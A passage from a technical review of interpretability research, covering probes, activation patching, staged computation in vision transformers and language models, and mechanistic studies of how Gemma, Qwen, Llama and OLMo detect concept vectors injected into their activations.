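The timing explanation fits the other models less well. A similar intervention helped Llama only modestly. In Phi-3, a probe could partly read the correct sum in the middle layers, which might explain why Phi-3 did best on shared errors. But the probe was also moderately successful in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which did worst. Having the sum available in time may not be enough if the model's consistency heads still compare only the stated numbers.

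Later layers contain information that could reveal an arithmetic error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on activations at the equals sign in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3. The probes could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer. In the deeper layers, classifiers trained on the same activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right.

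### Same or different?

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), an earlier study by Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, found a clearer order of stages in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The researchers trained these models to judge whether two objects were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and both shape and colour had to match. In a harder task, each image had two pairs of objects, and the model had to judge whether the pairs showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both were mismatched.

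Their main model had 12 layers, numbered from zero. It had already been trained with CLIP to match images with captions, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on each task. It reached 99.3% accuracy on the simple task and 98.3% on the harder one.

Each object covered four patches. In the early layers, these patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object, and this attention peaked at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 on the simple task and at layer 5 on the harder one. On the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked even later. Lepori and colleagues call the first part a perceptual stage, in which the model represents each object, and the second a relational stage, in which it compares them.

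Attention patterns alone can't establish that the answer depends on these comparisons, so the researchers also trained a swap that moves only an object's colour or only its shape from one image to another. If an image shows a red circle and a blue circle, for example, making the blue one red should change the answer to "same". The image that supplied the red also contained two different objects, so the swap couldn't work by importing the answer "same". The swaps succeeded in the early layers but did no better than chance from about layer 5 on. Swaps that used the wrong object from the other image also failed.

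Trained swaps can succeed along directions that a model doesn't normally use, as in the study of two-digit addition. Their failure from layer 5 is stronger evidence, because training should have found a usable direction if there was one. By layer 5, the model had probably finished reading colour and shape from the objects' own patches. That is slightly before attention between the objects peaks on the simple task, so the peak doesn't mark the handover between stages exactly.

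#### Readable information and used information

The harder task has an intermediate result, whether each pair matches, and Lepori and colleagues trained probes to read it from the pair's patches. The probes were almost perfect from around layer 5 onward. They then used each probe's direction for "different" as a steering vector, adding it to the patches of a matching pair to see whether the model would treat the pair as mismatched. This worked reliably at layer 5, but its success dropped steeply in deeper layers. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation had little effect.

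Information can stay in the residual stream long after the last component has used it, so a matching pair can remain recognisable in layers where changing its representation no longer changes the answer. For example, a probe that succeeds in layer 10 may be detecting information the model used in layer 5.

The object-counting model in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* shows the same pattern. It has 12 layers and gives its answer from an extra token, CLS. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's image patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count just as well from the CLS token, but replacing its activation changed the answer only in the final layers. The researchers suggest that attention was still writing new information from the image into the CLS token.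 If so, the middle-layer interventions came too early, like the one after layer 2 in the review sorter.

The opposite pattern, in which barely readable middle-layer patches influence the answer, appeared even when the patched object was in both images. When the researchers copied the object's state from an image with two objects into an image with only that object, the model answered "two", so the object's patch must have carried some information about the rest of the two-object image. With more objects, such patches raised the answer, but often not to the correct count.

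An intervention can also fail because of the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ways of finding a direction for a variable. Ordinary least-squares probes could read the variable, but intervening along their directions didn't change the output as expected. Interventions mostly worked when the probes were trained with a penalty on large weights and the penalty's strength was chosen by testing interventions. In the same-different study, the same kind of probe gave a working direction at layer 5, so the method is a less likely explanation for the failures at later layers. It could still be the cause, because the researchers trained a new probe for each layer.

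Researchers may also fail to find a direction that works for intervention, even where probes do well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe was perfect at every layer, and intervening along a single direction worked at layer 5. In BAGEL, the probe was almost as good, but intervening along one direction or several did not produce the specific effect the researchers were looking for.

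*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) applies the test to something a language model has to infer, the other speaker's level of expertise. Okamoto and Sarti had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. A probe identified the other speaker's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80 (79%, against 25% by chance) and was close to chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then added the difference in activations between two levels of expertise at various layers and measured how much of it reached a probe at the end of the network. About 1% did from layer 8, compared with 86% from layer 36.

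Part of this rise comes from the test itself. Okamoto and Sarti patched the same position where they measured the result, so a late patch passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, and a patch at the final layer must score close to 100%. The probe at the end is also a weak measure of expertise, since the level was barely readable there. Their other checks are more convincing. Late patches changed about a third of the model's five most probable next words, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. Even so, later layers could have recomputed the other speaker's level from the conversation and overwritten the early patch, so the result doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information at layer 8.

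### Training the stages into a model

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether encouraging the two stages would help a model learn. They trained models from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, adding a disentanglement loss, a pipeline loss, or both to the training loss. The disentanglement loss rewarded the model for storing shape and colour in separate halves of each patch's activations at layer 3. The pipeline loss rewarded some heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between objects in layers 6 and 7. On the harder task, it also rewarded attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

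| Added losses | Simple task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Disentanglement | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Pipeline | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% |

Either loss was enough for about 94% accuracy on the simple task. The harder task needed both, and even then the model scored only 77.4% on new combinations of shapes and colours. In further runs on the harder task, accuracy stayed near chance without the pipeline loss's reward for comparing the two objects in a pair, while removing its reward for attention within objects lowered accuracy by only a few points.

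These results show that the stages can help a model learn the task, but other models do well without them. The researchers also fine-tuned models pretrained on images by several other methods. The two stages were fairly clear in DINOv2 and only loosely present in a model trained to classify ImageNet photographs. DINO and MAE mixed within-object and between-object attention throughout the network, yet MAE reached 98.0% on the simple task and 93.4% on the harder one, and DINO reached 95.6% and 87.7%.

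A model can also have both stages and still fail the task. On realistic images of objects on a table, both CLIP and DINOv2 showed the two-stage attention pattern without further training. CLIP scored 93.9%, but DINOv2 scored 48.0%, which is no better than guessing. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the stages come from the amount of earlier training, since CLIP and DINOv2 had each seen over 100 million images, while DINO and MAE had seen about 1.3 million. The models also differ in their training methods, so this comparison can't establish that the amount of training is the cause.

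### Sharp stages or gradual change?

Some evidence for a sharp change in language models comes from research on removing layers to save compute. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to decode the answer after each layer. They subtracted the logit of the highest-scoring wrong option from that of the correct one and averaged the result over the questions. This margin was negative in the early layers and abruptly became positive at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. The models could still answer correctly without many of the layers after this point, but they failed once the removals reached the layers before it.

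The crossing point is weaker evidence for a separate decision stage than it seems. Any margin that rises from negative to positive has to cross zero, and even random guessing gives a negative margin, because the best of several wrong options usually beats the correct one. The decoded answers also changed in steps before the crossing. In Llama3-8B, one option dominated up to about layer 13, and the answers then spread over the other options before the correct one took the lead. The removal results are also hard to interpret because the procedure tended to remove late layers first, so the model had already lost much of its depth when the procedure reached the early ones. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the early layers were more sensitive to added noise, which supports the view that later layers depend on them.

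Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found more overlap between layers. When they deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of neighbouring layers often matters little. This would be surprising if most tasks depended on one particular layer passing information to another, although an average over ordinary text could hide a few tasks that do.

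Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages: combining neighbouring tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the final choice. In their experiments, a probe identified word senses most accurately around the middle of the network, where the decoded predictions were still very uncertain. The predictions then became steadily more certain over the remaining layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) also describes gradual revision, in which early layers tend to predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

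Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the outputs of many later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although the late layers were still important for the model's final output. The change between the two halves was fairly sudden, but the second half seemed to make many separate adjustments to the same prediction. A detector in such a model could pass on its evidence within a few layers and then settle its answer gradually, without a small group of components making the decision.

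The location of the change also varies between models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fairly distinct middle stage in Qwen models but a broader and more irregular pattern in Gemma3-12B. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that the layers that build features take up a stable share of the network as models grow. The layer number where the change occurs in one model is therefore a poor guide to where it occurs in another, though its relative depth may carry over within a model family.

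Summarising results can make a change look sharper or smoother than it is. If the logit difference falls from +4 to −4 in equal steps over eight layers, the answer still flips at a single layer. But if the model transfers the evidence at layer 10 for half of the reviews and at layer 16 for the other half, the average effect of patching declines in two steps, although each transfer is sudden. Plotting the logit difference for individual inputs avoids both problems.

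## Evidence features and a default "No" in the detection of injected concepts

The detectors described so far respond to a condition in the input. A researcher can also create the condition inside the model, by changing its activations without changing the text, and then ask the model whether it notices anything. This makes the stages easier to test, because the researcher knows which layer the evidence starts in.

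### The injection task

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and asked whether the model detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a concept to the residual stream. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing the injection and naming the concept about 20% of the time with a suitable layer and strength.

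Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. To make the vector for "bread", they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. If $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer and $v$ is the vector, the injection replaces $h$ with

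$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. In most experiments they injected at layer 37 with a strength of 4.

Over 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, the model reported an injected thought 38.2% of the time. It always did so for "garlic" and never for "silk". Without an injection, it never reported one, but this result depends on the prompt. Each prompt included a trial number from 1 to 10, and some higher numbers led the model to report thoughts when none had been injected. For example, with "Trial 30" it reliably reported an injected thought about apples.

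#### Detecting and naming

It is easier to explain how the model names an injected concept than how it detects the injection. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model could name the concept without detecting the injection. The vector has no such obvious connection to "Yes", the answer that reports a detection.

Macar and colleagues therefore measured naming separately. They started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checked whether it continued with the right concept. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late layers. The model can also deny detecting a thought in an answer that still reflects the injected concept. With "irony" injected, it denied detecting a thought and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

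A concept vector might still happen to push the model towards "Yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes all the yes-or-no detection in its own experiments to a general push of this kind. Macar and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea, in which the answer depends only on how far the injected vector points along one direction $w$. The model would then answer "Yes" when

$$\alpha\, w \cdot v > t.$$

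Since the model answers "No" without an injection, $t$ can't be negative, so $v$ and $-v$ can't both produce a "Yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that the model rarely detected.

The direction that separates often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones does matter a good deal. When the researchers replaced the often-detected concepts' values along it with values from the rarely detected group, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. But detection also fell, to 44.4%, when they kept the original values and swapped everything else. These results rule out a single direction with a threshold, but not a more complicated push towards "Yes" that would affect any question.

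### The search for a layer

To find where the model turns the injection into an answer, Macar and colleagues mean-ablated each later MLP in injected runs, replacing its output with its average from uninjected runs. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when they patched it from an injected run into an uninjected one. More than 60% of the detections remained after the ablation, however, so other layers either contribute or make up for the loss.

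Ablating whole attention layers in the same way, one at a time, had little effect. For each of the 50 heads with the highest gradient-based scores, the researchers also trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after the head adds its output. The probes predicted whether the model usually detects a concept. Adding a head's output lowered their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, and no single head improved it meaningfully.

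The probe result is weak evidence that heads don't matter, because a head can affect the answer without making the residual stream easier for a probe to read. Ablating one attention layer at a time can also miss heads in different layers that have the same effect. Macar and colleagues leave the role of attention open. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) find small groups of heads that affect the answer in a related task.

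### Transcoders and features

An MLP has thousands of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for an MLP that is meant to be easier to interpret. It takes the same input and learns to produce nearly the same output, but it uses many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

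Each feature reads the input $x$ along one direction, $r_i$, and its activation $f_i(x)$ is zero unless $r_i \cdot x$ is high enough. When active, the feature writes along another direction, $d_i$. We can use these directions to compare features in different layers. If $d_i \cdot r_j$ is negative, feature $i$'s output tends to lower the activation of a later feature $j$.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Macar and colleagues used a version with about 262,000 features per layer. To change a feature's activation from $F$ to $T$, they left the real MLP running and added $(T-F)\,d_i$ to its output. The intervention acts on Gemma itself, but the direction $d_i$ comes from the transcoder, and Gemma may not use it.

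Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give some idea of how large this risk is. In 13 transcoders, they looked for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single MLP neuron. These features accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers and very little in early ones. They tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random seed, and they matched the MLP's own computation well. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the computation poorly. Results about a particular feature in Gemma are therefore safer if it corresponds to a neuron, which one can check by comparing their weights.

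### Gates that hold the answer at "No"

Macar and colleagues used direct logit attribution to score every feature in the layers after the injection. They use the term "gates" for the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No".

The top-ranked gate is feature 9,959 in layer 45. In ordinary text it is active around an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the injection task it is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. A graph of activation against strength therefore looks like an upside-down V. Macar and colleagues conclude that these gates produce a default answer of "No", which an injection switches off.

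The word "ablation" is confusing here. To ablate a gate, the researchers set it to the value it has without an injection, which is high. Ablating a gate in an injected run therefore switches it back on. They tested the gates on 100 concepts:

| Run | Gates | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | Left alone (mostly low) | 39.5% |
| Injected | Reset to uninjected values (mostly high) | 10.1% |
| Not injected | Left alone (mostly high) | 0% |
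| Not injected | Set to injected values (mostly low) | At most 25.1% |

In the last row, the model reports an injected thought in up to a quarter of the trials with no concept injected, so low gates are enough to produce some "Yes" answers. Resetting the gates in injected runs had less effect on naming, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept reaches the output by other routes.

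Part of this result is unsurprising given the selection method, because features that push directly towards "No" should lower detection when a researcher turns them up. But the 200 features at the other end of the ranking, which pushed hardest towards "Yes", made almost no difference when the researchers reset them in injected runs or patched them into uninjected ones. A high direct attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee an effect.

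It is less clear whether the gates are specific to injected thoughts. A feature that promotes "No" in ordinary text might do the same for any yes-or-no question. One could set the gates to the values they take during injection and ask the model whether Paris is in Germany. If it answered "Yes", the gates would control a general preference for "No" that this detector uses.

### How carriers could produce the inverted V

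A single feature can't easily produce an inverted V, because it reads along one direction. If an injection raises its input, the opposite injection should lower it. So something between the injection and the gate has to respond to both injections.

The simplest solution uses two features that respond to opposite directions:

$$e_+ = \max(0, \alpha), \qquad e_- = \max(0, -\alpha).$$

If both lower the gate, whose activation without an injection is $g_0$, then

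$$g = \max\big(0,\; g_0 - k(e_+ + e_-)\big) = \max\big(0,\; g_0 - k|\alpha|\big).$$

With $g_0 = 4$ and $k = 1$, this gives:

| Strength $\alpha$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_+$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $e_-$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate $g$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so a concept vector can point in a huge number of directions. Macar and colleagues propose that many features, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to one of these directions. "Bread" and "granite" would then activate different carriers but suppress the same gates. In a two-stage hypothesis, the carriers are the evidence stage and the gates are the decision stage, though unusually the evidence works by removing a "No".

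The researchers classified a feature as a carrier if its activation rose with injection strength, correlated with detection, and correlated with naming, and if its writing direction opposed the reading direction of the top gates. About 441,000 features met all four criteria, or 7% of those in the layers after the injection. They were most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates were in layers 45 to 61. Some of the highest-ranked carriers were specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responded to "granite". Others responded to many concepts, including one that activates on informal interjections in ordinary text.

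Rescaling could also produce an inverted V, even without carriers. Gemma rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each MLP, so a large vector in any direction shrinks everything else in the stream, including whatever keeps the gate active. The gate's activation could therefore fall on both sides of the peak. If this were the main cause, longer concept vectors should be easier to detect, but the correlation between length and detection was slightly negative (−0.15). The base model, which Google had not yet trained as an assistant, rescales its stream in the same way but has a much weaker inverted V. Rescaling might still account for part of the shape.

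### From carriers to gates to the answer

Macar and colleagues tested the connection between carriers and the top gate on six concepts. When they reset all the carriers to their uninjected values, the gate's activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also raised the activation substantially. Resetting the control features, which had the weakest connection to the gate, barely changed it. Two other gates showed the same pattern.

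These controls show that resetting many features isn't enough by itself to raise the gate. They are weaker evidence that the carriers are special, because the researchers chose carriers partly for writing against the gate. Resetting a feature that rises with the injection and pushes the gate down should almost automatically raise the gate, while resetting a feature with hardly any connection to the gate should do nothing. The test could have failed, since the layers between a carrier and the gate might have cancelled the change, but the selection made success likely.

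The controls also can't show that the carriers represent evidence of an injection rather than evidence of a concept. A feature for geological terms is presumably active whenever a text discusses granite. If mentioning granite in the prompt lowered the gate as much as injecting it does, the model couldn't use the carriers alone to distinguish an injected concept from one in the prompt. It would need some further comparison with the context.

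The carriers' effect on the answer is much more diffuse than the gates'. Resetting the highest-ranked carriers barely changed detection. Resetting all 441,000 cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and setting them all to their injected values in uninjected runs raised it to only about 10.5%. These results are what one would expect if each carrier adds a little evidence and many overlap, or if most have nothing to do with detection and a few useful ones are scattered through the ranking.

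Another reason the result for the whole set is hard to interpret is that all 441,000 features rise with the injection. Resetting them therefore undoes much of what the injection did to the later layers, whatever role they play. Naming also fell, from 57.7% to 38.3%, a larger drop than resetting the gates caused. A fairer control would be an equally large set of features that rise just as much but don't write against the gates.

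#### Whether the links form a chain

Carriers affect the gates and gates affect the answer, but the carriers might influence the answer mainly by another route. Resetting the gates can't rule this out, because it restores their push towards "No", which, if strong enough, outweighs evidence for "Yes" from any source. A direct test would be to reset the carriers while holding the gates at their low, injected values, and check whether detection stays close to its original rate.

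Macar and colleagues approached this question with a method they call steering attribution. For a feature with activation $A$, it calculates

$$\frac{1}{\Delta P}\int_0^{\alpha} \frac{\partial P}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial s}\, ds,$$

where $P$ is a measure of the answer, such as the logit difference, and $\Delta P$ is its total change as the strength $s$ rises from 0 to $\alpha$. The second factor in the integral is how fast the feature responds to the injection, and the first is how fast the answer responds to the feature. Adding up their product over the whole range avoids the assumption, made in edge attribution patching, that these rates stay constant.

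For "bread", the main pathways led from food-related and more general features in layer 37, through carriers, to gate 9,959. This supports the proposed chain without relying on the ablations, but it is still an estimate from gradients. Nobody cut the path between the carriers and the gate to see how much the answer depended on it.

The top gate's activation also only weakly predicts which injections the model will detect. Its correlation with detection was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. A linear model using 4,500 features explained 62% of the variation in detection rate between concepts. The gate may be the largest single contributor, but the decision appears to depend on many features.

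### The effect of post-training

The base version of Gemma 3 27B answers the question without regard to the injection. It reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection at strengths up to 4. The finished model has about the same detection rate at strength 4 but no false alarms. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered both rates, so sensitivity must have improved.

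To find out which kind of training is responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. After pretraining, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The fine-tuned version reported an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The DPO version was the first with almost no false alarms and a moderate detection rate.

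The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version themselves on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one aspect of the training at a time:

| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts the two responses | +14.3 |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the better responses only | −13.5 |
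| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse responses therefore seems to matter, and so does its direction. The subject of the pairs mattered less, since training on mathematics, code or multilingual data alone produced some discrimination. The negative scores may partly come from the grading, because an injection can make an answer incoherent and the language model judge had to count incoherent answers as failures to detect.

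These experiments explain less about Gemma, the model in which the researchers found the gates. Applying DPO to Gemma's base version gave a difference of 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 for the finished model, so Google's training must have included something else that matters. The evidence that preference training produces detection comes mainly from OLMo, while the evidence for carriers and gates comes from Gemma. Connecting the two would require a study of OLMo's features.

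In Gemma, the comparison with the base model suggests that the circuit develops after pretraining. In the base model, the top gate's inverted V was substantially weaker, and ablating any single MLP or attention layer had no meaningful effect. However, the researchers applied transcoders trained on the finished model to the base model, so they could have missed features that only the base model has. The base model's answers also don't depend on the injection, so there was no detection for an ablation to remove.

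Some of the evidence may exist before post-training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences, chosen at random, and asked OLMo-3.1-32B which one it was. The base version answered almost perfectly when the disturbance was strong enough, but performed at chance when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. After DPO, the model answered "No" more often to that second question, and also to questions without a clear answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. They conclude that DPO raised the model's criterion for answering "Yes" without lowering its sensitivity. Random noise differs from a concept vector, but the result fits the idea that preference training adds a default "No" to a model that already has some of the evidence.

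The finished Gemma model also has more evidence than its answers show. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests from the model's residual stream, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gate kept its inverted V, so the gate isn't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

In another experiment, they trained a single constant vector, added in layer 29 on every trial, to make the model report injections correctly. On concepts outside the training set, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. With the vector added, gate 9,959 was suppressed and attribution shifted to features in layers 58 to 61, which suggests that Gemma can also report an injection in a way that depends much less on that gate.

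## Attention heads in the detection of injected concepts, and the objections

Macar and colleagues found that individual attention heads play almost no role when Gemma 3 27B reports an injected thought. Zou and colleagues used a task in which the model also has to say where the injection is, and found groups of heads that strongly affect such reports.

### Ten positions or none

Each prompt lists ten words, labelled 0 to 9. The researchers either add a concept vector to the residual stream at one of these words or change nothing, and the model has to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They score only the first output token and take the allowed answer with the highest logit, out of eleven. They therefore don't need a language model to judge free-form answers, and the tested model can't infer an injection from strange text it has already written.

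They repeated the task with letters and number words as labels, and with each set of labels in shuffled order. The averages over the six versions were:

| Model | Correct position when injected | "None" when not injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues obtained these scores under favourable conditions, choosing the best injection layer and strength for each model and keeping only the 300 concepts that the model located best. The best layers were very early, at layer 3 of 36 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two. Llama's answers are also less trustworthy than they appear from the first column, because Llama reported an injection on 37% of uninjected prompts.

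### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues use the term "gate heads" for middle-layer heads that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and "router heads" for heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports.

They looked for the gate heads as a group, because the effect of a single head can be too small to see. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ at the last token of the prompt, the patch that turns reports on is

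$$z_h = z_h^{\text{uninjected}} + m_h\,\big(z_h^{\text{injected}} - z_h^{\text{uninjected}}\big),$$

where the mask $m_h$ is 1 for exactly 32 heads and 0 for the rest. Each head in the search has an adjustable score, and the 32 highest-scoring heads get a 1. The researchers kept the model itself fixed and trained the scores to raise the logits of the position labels relative to "none". They trained a second mask for the reverse patch, which gives 32 heads their uninjected outputs during an injected run. The two masks share 16 to 18 heads, depending on the model.

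On concepts and word lists not used in training, the first patch raised the share of uninjected runs that ended in a position report by 31 to 50 percentage points. The reverse patch raised the share of injected runs that ended in "none" by 35 to 57 points. On validation data, patching random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. The group of 32 is less select than its 3–4% share of each model's heads suggests, because in Llama and Gemma it makes up a quarter of the 128 heads in the layers searched.

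The router heads were easier to find. In runs with an injected concept, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the injection, and measured how often the model still named the right position. The replacement made a difference only for two heads in layer 24 of Qwen, one in layer 17 of Llama and two in layer 29 of Gemma, all just after the layers that contain the gate heads.

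After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token that follows the affected word. To test whether this determines the answer, Zou and colleagues injected at one word but forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. Qwen then named that other word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%, though Gemma still named the injected word in 28%. Since nothing had been injected at the other word, the router heads seem to pass on mainly the position they attend to, even when there is no disturbance there.

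### Crossing the two groups

A crossed test can separate the roles of the gate heads and the router heads. Zou and colleagues started with an uninjected run, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at position $i$, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at a different position, $j$.

| Answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
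| $j$ (source of the router outputs) | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| $i$ (source of the gate outputs) | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each of the other eight positions | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

When the models name a position, they mostly follow the router heads. Llama named $i$ no more often than a position unrelated to either injection, so its gate heads appear to carry no usable information about location. The gate heads in Qwen and Gemma may carry a little. Llama's result is also noisier than the top row suggests, because a third of its answers named one of the eight unrelated positions.

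The training procedure encouraged part of this division of labour. While training the first mask, the researchers forced the router heads to attend to the right place, so nothing in the training favoured including heads that carry location. However, they selected all the heads using only ordered digits, and $j$ also beat $i$ in every model with the other five sets of labels. The margin was smallest in Gemma with shuffled number words, at 14.9% to 7.2%.

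They also combined the two groups in injected runs to test whether router heads that carry a position can produce a report by themselves. The table gives the share of "none" answers.

| Gate outputs | Router outputs | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Injected | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injected | Uninjected | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Uninjected | Injected | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
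| Uninjected | Uninjected | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

Gate-head outputs from a run without injection suppress most reports, even when the router heads supply a position. The router heads also affect whether the model reports anything, but much less than the gate heads do.

Most of the gate heads' effect reaches the answer directly or through components other than the router heads, so the results don't support calling the gate heads the evidence stage and the router heads the decision stage, even though the gate heads come first. In uninjected runs of Gemma, giving the gate heads their injected outputs raised position reports from 12.2% to 62.6% when the router heads were free to respond, and to 42.7% when the researchers held the router heads at their uninjected outputs. Only about 40% of the rise therefore depends on the router heads' response. The same calculation gives about 18% in Qwen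 and 5% in Llama.

More plausibly, both groups of heads bring evidence to the last token, one about whether there was an injection and the other about where, and something later weighs that evidence against "none". Zou and colleagues studied only attention heads, so they can't tell whether MLPs make that decision.

### Why the models locate some concepts better than others

Some injected concepts are much easier for the models to locate than others, even at the same layer and relative strength. Injecting these concepts might change the gate heads' input more, or the heads might be better able to detect the change. Zou and colleagues compared the two explanations by splitting a head's computation into parts.

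An injection changes the keys at the ten candidate positions. One can write the effect of this change, $\Delta K$, on how well the keys match a head's query, $q$, as a sum of components:

$$\Delta K\, q = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot q)\,u_k.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of a component, $v_k \cdot q$ is how strongly the query responds to that component's direction, and $u_k$ describes how the response is spread over the ten positions. Even a large change has no effect if it is at right angles to the query.

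In Qwen, the largest component had an average size of 9.7 for easily located concepts and 7.9 for poorly located ones, a ratio of 1.22. The query's response to that component's direction was 2.04 for the first group and 1.13 for the second, a ratio of 1.80. The queries were equally long in both groups, so the difference in response comes from alignment. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.08 for size and 1.20 for alignment in Llama, and 1.14 and 1.55 in Gemma. What the heads copied after attending also differed more in alignment than in size. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding in Gemma 3 27B that longer concept vectors were no easier to detect.

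These comparisons are correlational, and the researchers didn't change the alignment directly to see whether a poorly located concept became easier to locate. They did show that the gate heads' outputs affect accuracy. When they subtracted the five largest components of the injection's effect on what each gate head copies, the rate of correct answers fell from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. Subtracting all the smaller components instead lowered the rate by at most four points.

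### Two meanings of "gate"

The two studies use "gate" for nearly opposite things. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, gates are MLP features that promote "No", and evidence carriers switch them off when a concept is injected. In the study by Zou and colleagues, gate heads promote a report when their outputs are those produced under injection. But resetting either kind of gate to its uninjected state suppresses reports.

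The real disagreement is about whether heads matter. At least three differences between the experiments could explain it.

Whether detection requires attention depends on where the concept is injected. Zou and colleagues inject at a single word in the middle of the prompt, and the model answers at the end, so at least one attention head has to carry the signal there. In the kind of test that Lindsey introduced and Macar and colleagues adapted, the injection continues while the model writes its answer, so the signal is already present at those positions and MLPs can respond to it without attention.

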